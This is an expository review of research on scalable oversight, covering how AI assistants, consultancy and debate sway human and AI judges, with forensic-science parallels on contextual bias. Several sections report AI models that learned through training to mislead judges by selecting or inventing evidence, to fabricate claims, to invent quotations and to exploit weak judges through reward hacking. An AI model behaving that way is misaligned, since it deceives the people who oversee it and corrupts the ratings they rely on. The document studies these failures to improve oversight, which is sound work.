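### Evidence that the assistant selected

An assistant can steer judges through its choice of quotations even when its verdict is hidden. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the quotations came from a run in which the assistant had reached its majority verdict, so they could favour that verdict.

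Developers had trained that assistant to look for evidence on both sides, and software checked that its quotations were genuine. But scalable oversight also has to work with systems that might deceive the judge, and a deceptive assistant could support a false conclusion using only genuine quotations. No experiment described here showed judges evidence chosen to deceive them, so the finding that evidence did no harm may not apply to deceptive assistants.

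These experiments also don't establish that showing evidence works best for other judges and other assistants. Nearly all the participants were crowd workers, and specialists might make better use of an assistant's reasoning or be more willing to reject it. Jain and colleagues tested one assistant on single sentences whose truth people could usually look up. Xu and colleagues also used one model, and their "unaided" participants were allowed to consult other AI tools. Shi and colleagues used two models, but each provided a different form of assistance, so they couldn't separate the effect of the display from that of the model.

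## Do opposing arguments or the judge's own research correct the bias?

A judge who relies on one assistant sees only the evidence and reasons that the assistant selected. The judge could try to correct for this by also reading the case for the opposite answer or by investigating the question independently. Recchia and colleagues tested both approaches with people who knew the AI's answer, and neither improved their overall accuracy. Opposing arguments have helped more in other experiments, but most of those experiments removed the judge's main reason for trusting the AI.

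### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, one AI (the consultant) argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline for debate between two AIs. They usually assign the consultant's answer at random, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. In everyday use, it is nearly always open consultancy, because nobody tells the model which side to take.

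Randomly assigning the side an AI consultant argues for gives researchers plenty of wrong answers to study, even when the AI is usually right. But these experiments can't measure the bias that comes from knowing the AI's own answer, because the judge never learns it. If a chatbot that is right 90% of the time answers that the Forth Bridge opened in 1882, the judge has a reason to believe it before reading any argument, and may stop looking for reasons against it. If a coin toss decided that a consultant would argue for 1882, the judge has no such reason and can be persuaded only by the consultant's arguments.

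Assigning the consultant a random side also changes how deference affects the judge's measured accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. With random sides, the judge's accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. If the consultant picks its own side and is right 84% of the time, the same judge's accuracy is 0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 10% = 77%. The judge doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones in either case, but a new oversight method has to beat 50% in the first experiment and 77% in the second.

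Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge that assigning sides at random probably makes consultancy easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that existing debate experiments don't generalise to other oversight methods. They propose measuring how much a method favours an AI that tells the truth over one that deceives.

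Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges in open consultancy and in "open debate", where one debater argues for the answer it chose and a second argues against that answer. In open consultancy, the judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, they did much better than in consultancy when the first debater had chosen the wrong answer, and somewhat worse when it had chosen the right one.

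Even this analysis doesn't measure the effect of knowing the AI's real answer. The researchers selected existing consultancies in which the assigned side happened to match the model's own answer, rather than running new ones in which the AI chose its side. The judges therefore had no indication that the consultant believed what it was arguing.

### Talking to a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested people who did have reason to trust the model. In a first experiment, which they later called preliminary, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, because participants were unlikely to know much about these subjects. The researchers gave each participant three questions that an early GPT model had already answered correctly and one that it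 had answered wrongly, and told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always.

Participants gave a probability for each answer before any contact with the model. They then questioned it freely, without using the web, and gave a final probability. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments that a model had written, one for each answer.

Participants initially gave the model's answer about a 53% chance of being right, and after the conversation they gave it 81%. The model helped them, raising their accuracy from 55% to 71%. But the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave.

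The researchers measured these shifts in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability someone gives to an answer. On this scale, a move from 90% to 95% is larger than a move from 50% to 55% because it halves the remaining doubt. The log-odds are 0.12 at 53% and 1.45 at 81%, so the average shift towards the model's answer was 1.33.

Participants who had read arguments for both sides shifted by 1.07, and the others by 1.60. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 74% after the smaller shift and 83% after the larger one. The opposing arguments therefore weakened the influence of the model's answer but left much of it in place.

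It is less clear that the arguments helped people tell when to resist the model. Participants shifted less when the model was wrong (0.80) than when it was right (1.51), but reading both arguments didn't significantly widen this gap. In an unplanned analysis, however, people who read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Across all questions, accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

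The arguments also made people's probabilities less accurate, as measured by the Brier score. This standard measure is based on the squared gap between the probability someone gives and what turns out to be true. Someone who gives 80% to an answer has a gap of 0.2 if it is right and 0.8 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Lower scores are better, and the average was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people without the arguments deferred more confidently to the model, which improved their scores because the model was right on three questions out of four. With a less accurate model, the same confidence would have made their scores worse.

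Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant may just have deferred to it. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from different replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

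### Twenty minutes of research

In the main experiment, people had more time and could look things up. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability. As before, GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that they were usually but not always right.

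Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For example, for a translation into Lojban, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two words the choice depended on.

| Final accuracy | With AI-written research questions | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 106 participants | 73% | 74% |
| First wave (67 participants) | 72% | 74% |
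| Second wave (39 participants) | 75% | 74% |

The research questions made no significant difference overall. They seemed to do harm in the first wave, where the two-point difference was statistically significant, but not in the second. Between the waves, the researchers had added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and told participants they could stop when further research seemed pointless. These changes may have helped, but the second wave was small and the researchers hadn't planned to compare the waves.

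The questions didn't help partly because many of them were poor. Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 answers GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. The questions also seem to have encouraged doubt about GPT-4's correct answers. Participants who received them shifted less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but no less when it was wrong.

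More worryingly, after participants read a wrong answer from GPT-4 and spent 20 minutes checking it, they were on average more confident in it than before checking. This happened with and without the research questions, and also in the second wave, when a mistake cost them $15.

Participants' explanations suggest why. One person had found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded the answer must be correct. Another couldn't work out the answer to a legal question and leaned towards the AI's because "more often than not, AI is correct". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They think participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, even one that didn't settle the question.

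Some increase in confidence is reasonable, because failing to find a contradiction is evidence that an answer is right. That evidence is stronger when the search was more likely to expose a mistake. Suppose a judge is 75% sure of an answer, and a search would expose a wrong answer 40% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, the judge's confidence should rise to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6), or about 83%. If the search would expose only 10% of wrong answers, confidence should rise to only about 77%. A person with no medical training who is checking a question about surgery is probably closer to the second case, but may feel sure of the answer after 20 minutes of reading.

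The experiment can't show how much of the rising confidence was due to seeing the AI's answer. GPT-4 may have failed on questions where the most accessible sources are misleading. If so, people who had never seen its answer would also have become more confident in the wrong answer. Research did help on average. In the group without research questions, research roughly doubled the odds that participants assigned to the correct answer.

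The best comparison would be with people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. Recchia and colleagues recruited only ten such people and didn't assign them at random. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as everyone else's, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers may have lowered the accuracy of the best researchers and raised that of the worst, but ten people are far too few to establish this.

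### Why an earlier experiment looked more promising

These results were more discouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues (2022), who found that people chatting with an AI model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought participants' questioning strategies helped, such as cross-examining the model and asking it for particular facts. If so, even a simple conversation could give people some ability to oversee a more knowledgeable system.

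Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and counted how many messages participants had sent. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Accuracy in the original experiment was highest when participants sent no messages. These results are evidence against the idea that careful questioning produced the gains.

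Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody evaluates the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time both on those questions and on the rest. Their combined accuracy is 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%. If the model improves to 95%, their combined accuracy is 96.5%, only 1.5 points better than the model alone. The person still catches none of the model's mistakes on unfamiliar questions, where oversight is most needed.

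The transcripts don't prove this explanation. People probably talk longer about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so long conversations may reflect difficulty rather than cause errors. The pattern was also absent from the other test, QuALITY, in which participants had five minutes to answer questions about a long story. They didn't have time to read the whole story, so they could rarely have known the answer already, and the gains on that test must have come from something else. But the reanalysis shows that outperforming both the person alone and the model alone isn't enough to demonstrate oversight.

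### Persuasive consultants and human judges

In early experiments, debate worked best when the debaters could read something that the judge could not. Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate questions about stories that were hidden from the judge, and both human and AI judges became more accurate. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues also found that judges who heard from only one consultant agreed more often when the consultant was more persuasive, which made them less accurate.

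When the consultant's side is assigned at random, persuasiveness lowers the judge's accuracy only if it raises acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones. This can happen when judges already accept most right answers, because they have more room to accept additional wrong ones. Suppose judges accept a weak consultant's argument 85% of the time when it is right and 35% when it is wrong. Their accuracy is the average of 85% and 65%, which is 75%. If a more persuasive consultant raises those acceptance rates to 90% and 60%, accuracy falls to 65%. In open consultancy, a stronger model would also be right more often, so the judge's overall accuracy might rise even if the judge caught a smaller share of the model's mistakes.

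Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found that training models to win debates made an AI judge more accurate. The strongest baseline they tested was "double consultancy", which resembles the pair of opposing arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. This suggests that some of the benefit of debate comes from seeing both sides, whether or not the debaters answer each other.

More recent experiments have tested judges who start with beliefs of their own. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. Participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after either a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy barely changed overall accuracy (61.4% to 60.0%) because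 large gains and losses mostly offset each other.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge's final answer was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when a consultant argued against it. In all, judges changed about 79 wrong answers to right ones and 85 right answers to wrong ones. Some judges also abandoned a right answer that the consultant supported (first row), so not every change was due to persuasion.

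People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Among the sceptics, the two methods produced similar patterns of change.

Debate also produced better Brier scores than consultancy (0.231 against 0.335), whereas opposing arguments made them worse in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. The difference may come from how often the adviser was right. Rahman and colleagues' consultant was right only half the time, so people who confidently trusted it made many confident mistakes. Recchia and colleagues' model was right three times out of four, so confident trust did much less harm.

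In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". Each human judge saw only one exchange and chose between two statements before and after it. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

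The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started well below chance, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, a gap that could be random variation with roughly 80 to 90 judges in each group. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. The study supports debate, but it doesn't establish how much better it is than consultancy.

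Carro and colleagues also looked at ways of combining several judges' answers after a debate. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Weighting each judge's vote by their confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Hearing opposing arguments can introduce another bias, because a judge may be swayed by how a side argues rather than by the strength of its case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. The manipulative style moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, and it could help a side accusing an innocent suspect as well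 as one accusing the culprit. The researchers used only manipulations that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the effect might be smaller in an average debate. However, training an AI debater to win would reward it for finding such manipulations.

### When hearing both sides helps

Recchia and colleagues found that opposing arguments help human judges most when the AI's own answer is wrong, and Kenton and colleagues found the same with AI judges. But a good argument for the wrong answer can also lead a judge to reject a right one. Suppose debate raises accuracy by 20 percentage points where the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 points where the AI is right. Debate then improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 80% of the time. Above that level, it could still be worth using if missing an error is much worse than rejecting a right answer.

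Recchia and colleagues didn't find this drawback in their first experiment. But the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues gives another reason for caution, because its debate display prevented over-reliance without helping judges when the assistant was right.

Debate also seems to need debaters who can tell the judge something new. When Kenton and colleagues hid an article from AI judges but not from the debaters, the judges were usually more accurate with debate than when answering alone. When judges and debaters had the same information, debate gave little or no advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro et al., 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

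Debate is still a poor substitute for reading the evidence. Kenton and colleagues' AI judges were most accurate when they could read the article themselves, with no debate. For human judges, reading the source may take too long or require knowledge they don't have, as it did for the people researching surgery and Lojban. Debate might help most in those cases by directing the judge to the few passages that matter, provided the judge can check that the quotations are genuine.

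Results with human judges may not carry over to AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Using debate in training has given more encouraging results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained alone on mathematics problems quickly learned to exploit a weaker AI judge, but adding a critic to argue against it kept the judge's verdicts reliable throughout training. The researchers caution that without limits on the debaters, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead.

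None of these experiments fully tests whether debate corrects the bias that comes from knowing the AI's real answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading AI model. The experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues don't fill that gap, because both assigned the consultant a side to argue.

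Hiding the AI's answer during a debate may not remove the bias either. Recchia and colleagues point out that judges may guess what the model would say, and call the result an "implicit consultancy effect". For example, a judge deciding whether a powerful model is safe can guess that the model would claim to be safe. If the model has been right about almost everything else, the judge may believe that claim before the debate begins.

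## When is a judge right to be moved by the assistant?

A judge who changes a verdict after reading a critique may have been biased, but may also have learned something, because a critique can point out a fault in the output itself. By contrast, a fingerprint examiner who changes a conclusion after hearing of a confession is relying on something other than the prints, since a confession contains no information about ridge patterns.

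### The parts of a critique

Suppose a critique of the sentence about the Forth Bridge reads, "Inaccurate. The sentence confuses the start of work with the opening. The railway museum's page gives 1890 in its second paragraph." The critique contains a bare verdict ("Inaccurate"), an argument (that the sentence confuses two dates) and a reference the judge can check (the museum's page).

The pointer leads the judge to new evidence. Once the judge has read the museum's page, the critic's usual reliability hardly matters. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. The paper gives the example of a maze. Finding out whether it has a way out could take a long search, but anyone can quickly check a path that an AI has drawn.

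Even a poor adviser can help if people can recognise when it is right. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts images into 1,000 categories, is right half the time alone, and gets advice from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person always recognises the AI's correct answers, accuracy rises to 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%.

Fok and Weld also compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and AI together outperformed either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce the gain without the explanation. This supports their theory, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations were checkable. An experiment that varied only whether the explanation let people check the answer would be stronger evidence.

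Checking may settle the question in only one direction. If the AI's path runs through a wall, the maze may still have another way out. Similarly, a judge who confirms an alleged fault knows that the output is faulty, but one who rules it out still doesn't know that the output is sound.

The judge also has to do the checking. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, adding a critic made AI judges better in three of five model pairings, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, judges with a critic verified answers much less often and treated the critic's objections as testimony. The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judges, so they may have had little to add even if the judges had checked.

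An argument is useful to the extent that the judge can check its steps. When the judge relies on steps they can't check, they are trusting the assistant, just as they would with a verdict given without reasons. Such a verdict is task-irrelevant by the National Commission's test, but following it can still make a judge more accurate if the assistant is right often enough.

### When giving way makes a judge more accurate

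Suppose a judge answers questions with two possible answers, each equally likely to be correct. The judge is right 70% of the time, and the assistant's errors are independent of the judge's. The table compares an assistant that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 80%.

| | 60% assistant | 80% assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 42% | 56% |
| Only the judge right | 28% | 14% |
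| Only the assistant right | 18% | 24% |
| Both wrong | 12% | 6% |
| **Judge's accuracy if the judge:** | | |
| never gives way | 70% | 70% |
| gives way in half of disagreements, at random | 65% | 75% |
| always gives way | 60% | 80% |

The judge and the assistant that is right 60% of the time disagree on 46% of items, and the judge is right on most of these. If the judge adopts the assistant's answer in half of these disagreements, 14% of all items change from right to wrong and only 9% change from wrong to right, so the judge's accuracy falls from 70% to 65%. The judges in the study by Jain and colleagues were in a similar position on the low-confidence sentences, where the assistant was right about 60% of the time and unaided judges about 67%.

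A judge who can't tell when to overrule the 80% assistant should always defer to it. The judge's overall accuracy would rise by ten points, but accuracy on the items where the assistant is wrong would fall from 70% to zero. By the definition used so far, this is extreme over-reliance. Over-reliance therefore doesn't prove that the judge chose poorly given the information available.

Fok and Weld make a similar distinction. If reliance is "outcome-graded", following an AI that turns out to be wrong is a mistake. If it is "strategy-graded", following the AI is appropriate when the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person knew. By the second standard, someone who sees the best doctor in the world and has a bad outcome hasn't necessarily chosen badly.

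*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI that disagrees with them from how well they choose when to follow it. In the example with the 80% assistant, a judge who gives way in a random half of the disagreements is right 75% of the time. A judge who gives way equally often, but only where the assistant is right, is right 56% + 19% + 14% = 89% of the time. Perfect choices in every disagreement would raise this to 94%. Most of the random judge's shortfall therefore comes from choosing the wrong disagreements to give way in. A checkable pointer can improve those choices, while a judge given only a bare verdict has little to go on except their own confidence.

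### What agreement is worth

A judge who always gives way may be more accurate but no longer provides an independent check. If a 70% judge and an 80% assistant reach the same answer independently, the probability that they are right is

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62, or 90.3%.

If the judge always defers to the assistant, the two agree on every item and are right only 80% of the time. Anyone who treats their judgments as independent would expect about 97 errors in 1,000 items but get 200. An independent judge would also have disagreed with the assistant on 380 of those items, flagging them for another look.

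Even without deference, 90.3% is probably too high for real tasks, because hard items tend to mislead both people and AI systems. Deference adds to the problem, and we can't tell from the final verdicts how much of the agreement it caused.

### The forensic dispute about context

Forensic scientists similarly disagree about whether examiners should use everything they know. Curley, Munro and colleagues argue that irrelevant context can sometimes make examiners more accurate. They expect most pairs of samples in real casework to match, so an examiner who leans towards a match when in doubt may be right more often. They also cite Whitman and Koppl, who consider it rational for examiners to combine prior beliefs about a suspect's guilt with the physical evidence.

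Context can also help laboratories choose the right tests. The Open University's *CSI*, an article by Curley and Munro, mentions a rape and homicide case in which detectives told a laboratory to look only for semen, and its examiners missed blood that turned out to be crucial. This is a good reason to give context to whoever chooses the tests, but it doesn't show that someone comparing fingerprints needs to know about a confession.

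Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, models what happens when context makes examiners more willing to declare a match. Thompson measures how similar two prints look in standard deviations above the average for prints from different fingers. After fitting the model to a large study of fingerprint examiners, Thompson estimated that they declared a match when similarity exceeded 2.97. At that threshold, examiners are about 500 times as likely to declare a match when the prints come from the same finger as when they don't. Lowering the threshold to 2.75 reduces the ratio to about 250, and lowering it to 2.0 reduces it to about 39, because false matches increase proportionally much faster than true ones.

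Thompson then imagined the examiner working in a legal system with an eyewitness who identifies 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if the examiner and the eyewitness both identify the suspect. If the eyewitness identifies the suspect but the fingerprint result is inconclusive, the court convicts half the time. Otherwise it acquits. Each correct verdict scores +1, each acquittal of a guilty person −1, and each conviction of an innocent person −10.

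The table shows four of Thompson's thresholds. The threshold for excluding a suspect falls along with the threshold for a match. The share of correct verdicts is calculated from Thompson's figures for a system in which half the suspects are guilty. The last three columns give the score per 100 suspects.

| Match threshold | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts | Score, 10% guilty | Score, 50% guilty | Score, 90% guilty |
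| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.50 | 53.2% | 0.6% | 76.3% | 85 | 50 | 15 |
| 3.00 | 62.4% | 1.6% | 80.4% | 77 | 54 | 31 |
| 2.50 | 69.6% | 3.5% | 83.1% | 59 | 50 | 41 |
| 2.00 | 74.4% | 6.3% | 84.1% | 33 | 40 | 47 |

Lowering the threshold from 3.00 to 2.00 raises the share of correct verdicts from 80.4% to 84.1%, as Curley, Munro and colleagues might expect, but it also makes an innocent suspect almost four times as likely to be convicted. Thompson's analysis doesn't refute the claim that context makes decisions more accurate, although *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) presents it as an answer to people who make that claim. The analysis shows that decisions can become more accurate overall while more innocent people are convicted, and that the lower threshold even gives a better total score when 90% of suspects are guilty.

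Thompson accepts that examiners might improve the overall result by adjusting their thresholds to the strength of the other evidence. But Thompson argues that they shouldn't, partly because they usually hear about that evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted, and partly because weighing the whole case is the court's job. If examiners do adjust their thresholds, Thompson thinks they should at least disclose it.

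Disclosure matters because a jury may otherwise count the same evidence twice. On Thompson's figures, an eyewitness identification raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 73%. In the extreme case where an examiner's report only reflects the eyewitness's identification, a jury that took the report for independent evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 88%. Thompson calls the general problem the "criminalist's paradox", in which an examiner becomes more accurate by using other evidence but makes the legal system less accurate. Curley, Munro and colleagues acknowledge this danger and accept that using such context may be legally and ethically wrong.

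The model shows the effect of a given shift in threshold, but not how far context shifts real examiners' thresholds. Thompson acknowledges that little is known about how examiners set their thresholds in casework.

### Is an assisted judge an examiner or a juror?

The argument that context helps applies best when the judge's verdict is final. If nobody else will weigh the assistant's opinion, the judge is like a juror and should use everything that helps reach the right answer, including the assistant's track record. Thompson's argument applies when someone else will combine the judge's verdict with the assistant's, or use the judge's verdict to measure how often the assistant is wrong. The judge is then more like an examiner, and a verdict that already includes the assistant's opinion will mislead whoever uses it. Hybridisation needs this kind of judge because it combines separate ratings.

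Thompson's thresholds also have a counterpart in fault-finding. A judge has to decide how much evidence of a fault is enough to reject an output, and a critique may lower that threshold. If 10% of outputs are faulty and wrongly rejecting one is a serious mistake, a lower threshold does harm, as it does when few suspects are guilty. In AI oversight, however, missing a dangerous flaw in a program can be much worse than rejecting a sound program, so the developer may want judges to have a low threshold. The developer should set that threshold deliberately rather than let it depend on how forcefully the assistant writes.

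### How bias spreads from one judge to the next

Dror distinguishes two ways bias can spread through a legal system. In a bias cascade, the same biasing information reaches several people. For example, a DNA examiner and a fingerprint examiner may both hear that an eyewitness identified the suspect. In a bias snowball, people who have been influenced go on to influence others. If the identification has influenced the DNA result and the fingerprint examiner hears about both, the fingerprint examiner has two apparent reasons to expect a match.

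Snowballing bias can also be circular. Curley, Munro and colleagues describe the wrongful conviction of Josiah Sutton for rape. The victim's identification of Sutton influenced how analysts interpreted the DNA, and the DNA result reportedly influenced the victim's testimony in court. The case looked strong because the jury assumed the two pieces of evidence were independent.

Dror reports that in 2024 an Oregon court barred prosecutors from saying that a second firearms examiner had verified the first examiner's conclusions, because the second examiner knew those conclusions before starting work.

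Showing the same wrong verdict to five judges can lead them all to the same error, and training a new model on their answers could compound it. Developers often train a reward model to predict human ratings, then use its scores to train other models. If an assistant has persuaded judges to approve a certain kind of error, the reward model may learn to score that error highly, and the next model or assistant may make it more often.

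Written critiques could spread bias further than ratings. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes training reward models with general criteria drawn from human critiques, which are then used to judge other outputs, including ones nobody has critiqued. This makes good critiques more useful, but it could also spread a mistaken criterion. The risk is greater if the "human" critiques began as AI text, as when contractors edited CriticGPT's comments.

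*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that approving a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because approval teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejection only withholds a reward. If so, an assistant that persuades judges to approve bad work does more harm in training than a critic that persuades them to reject good work. This seems less certain if the critic makes the same false complaint every time, because the model would then learn to avoid something harmless or useful.

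Developers can break the loop when they can establish the right answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model critiques a stronger model's answers and the stronger model revises them. The researchers train only on critiques that led to a correct revision and also passed a separate check for relevance and usefulness. But *Critique-RL* (2025) found that rewarding a critic only for correct revisions made it more helpful without properly developing its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

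These methods are of limited use on the tasks where human judgement matters most, because the answers to those tasks are hard to check. The studies described here also don't trace a bias from an assistant to a judge, then into a new model and on to another judge. Each step is plausible, but it is unknown whether bias would build up this way, or how quickly.

### When training rewards persuasion

The forensic comparison is weakest on how the information that sways the judge is shaped. Police and lawyers may slant a case, but nobody tests thousands of versions of a confession on fingerprint examiners and keeps the ones that change the most conclusions. Training an AI system on human approval can do something close to this.

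Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect with small models of the time in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model answered a question about a long text and argued for its answer. People had three minutes, with the text in front of them, to decide whether the answer was right. The researchers compared the model before and after training on rewards that imitated human judgements.

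Training the model made people approve more of its answers, but the answers were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another that was based on users' preferences between chatbots. The model had learned to select favourable evidence, invent evidence and build consistent arguments for false answers, although nobody had instructed it to mislead.

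The researchers found a similar effect with computer programs. People had ten minutes, and they accepted 18.3 percentage points more wrong programs after the model's training. Because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote simple tests, the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests instead of using a model of human ratings. The result therefore shows what can happen when judges check only the easy cases. In both tasks, people had little time, and the model defended its own work, as in open consultancy. A separate assistant might have less incentive to defend a wrong answer, unless its developers also trained it on approval.

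More recent models can learn the same behaviour when training rewards persuasion directly. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) had models act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each prosecutor could use a fixed list of evidence and was rewarded for how far it moved an AI juror towards conviction. When the juror began 10% convinced, training raised the smaller model's average effect on the juror from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

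Logical argument was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, as were misrepresentation and false information. The reward did not depend on whether the assistant persuaded honestly, so training could favour whichever method was easiest to learn. Wei and colleagues also found that anchoring was effective, and they class it as an acceptable strategy, so an assistant could avoid everything on their list of misconduct and still bias a judge.

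Not all the invented claims were deliberate. When asked whether such claims were true, models at later stages of training were worse at recognising the false ones. Training models to detect fabrications did not reliably make their persuasion more honest. Combining guidance on acceptable strategies, penalties for unacceptable ones and a small number of honest examples worked best. The juror was an AI, and another copy of the same model identified the misconduct, so the size of the effect on human judges is unknown.

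Not every assistant learns this way. The assistant that Jain and colleagues tested learned from human-written fact-checks. The people who ranked CriticGPT's critiques usually knew of a real bug in the code, which made them less likely to favor a critique that was merely persuasive.

Telling a model to be honest may not work if training rewards it for winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers told a critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it whenever an AI judge rejected the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. It also learned to complain about trivial ambiguities in the problems' wording. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations, and the judge was easily swayed.

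## How do forensic laboratories keep information from biasing examiners?

Telling examiners to ignore a confession doesn't seem to work, so laboratories try to control what examiners see and when they see it. They can withhold a confession because nobody needs it to compare fingerprints. But an examiner does need the suspect's print, which can also bias how they read the print from the crime scene. The main remedy for information like this is to withhold it until the examiner has recorded what the crime-scene evidence shows.

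### Sequential unmasking for DNA

*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed this approach for DNA laboratories, where analysts often knew the suspect's profile while still interpreting the crime sample. The procedure has five steps.

1. The analyst interprets the crime sample alone. This means listing the alleles (the DNA variants found at each tested location), estimating how many people contributed, and judging how likely it is that the test missed some alleles.
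2. The analyst records which alleles would include or exclude a person as a possible contributor.
3. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be in the sample, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and records what the remaining DNA shows.
4. The laboratory calculates how common people with a fitting profile are in the population.
5. The analyst sees the suspects' profiles and checks whether they fit.

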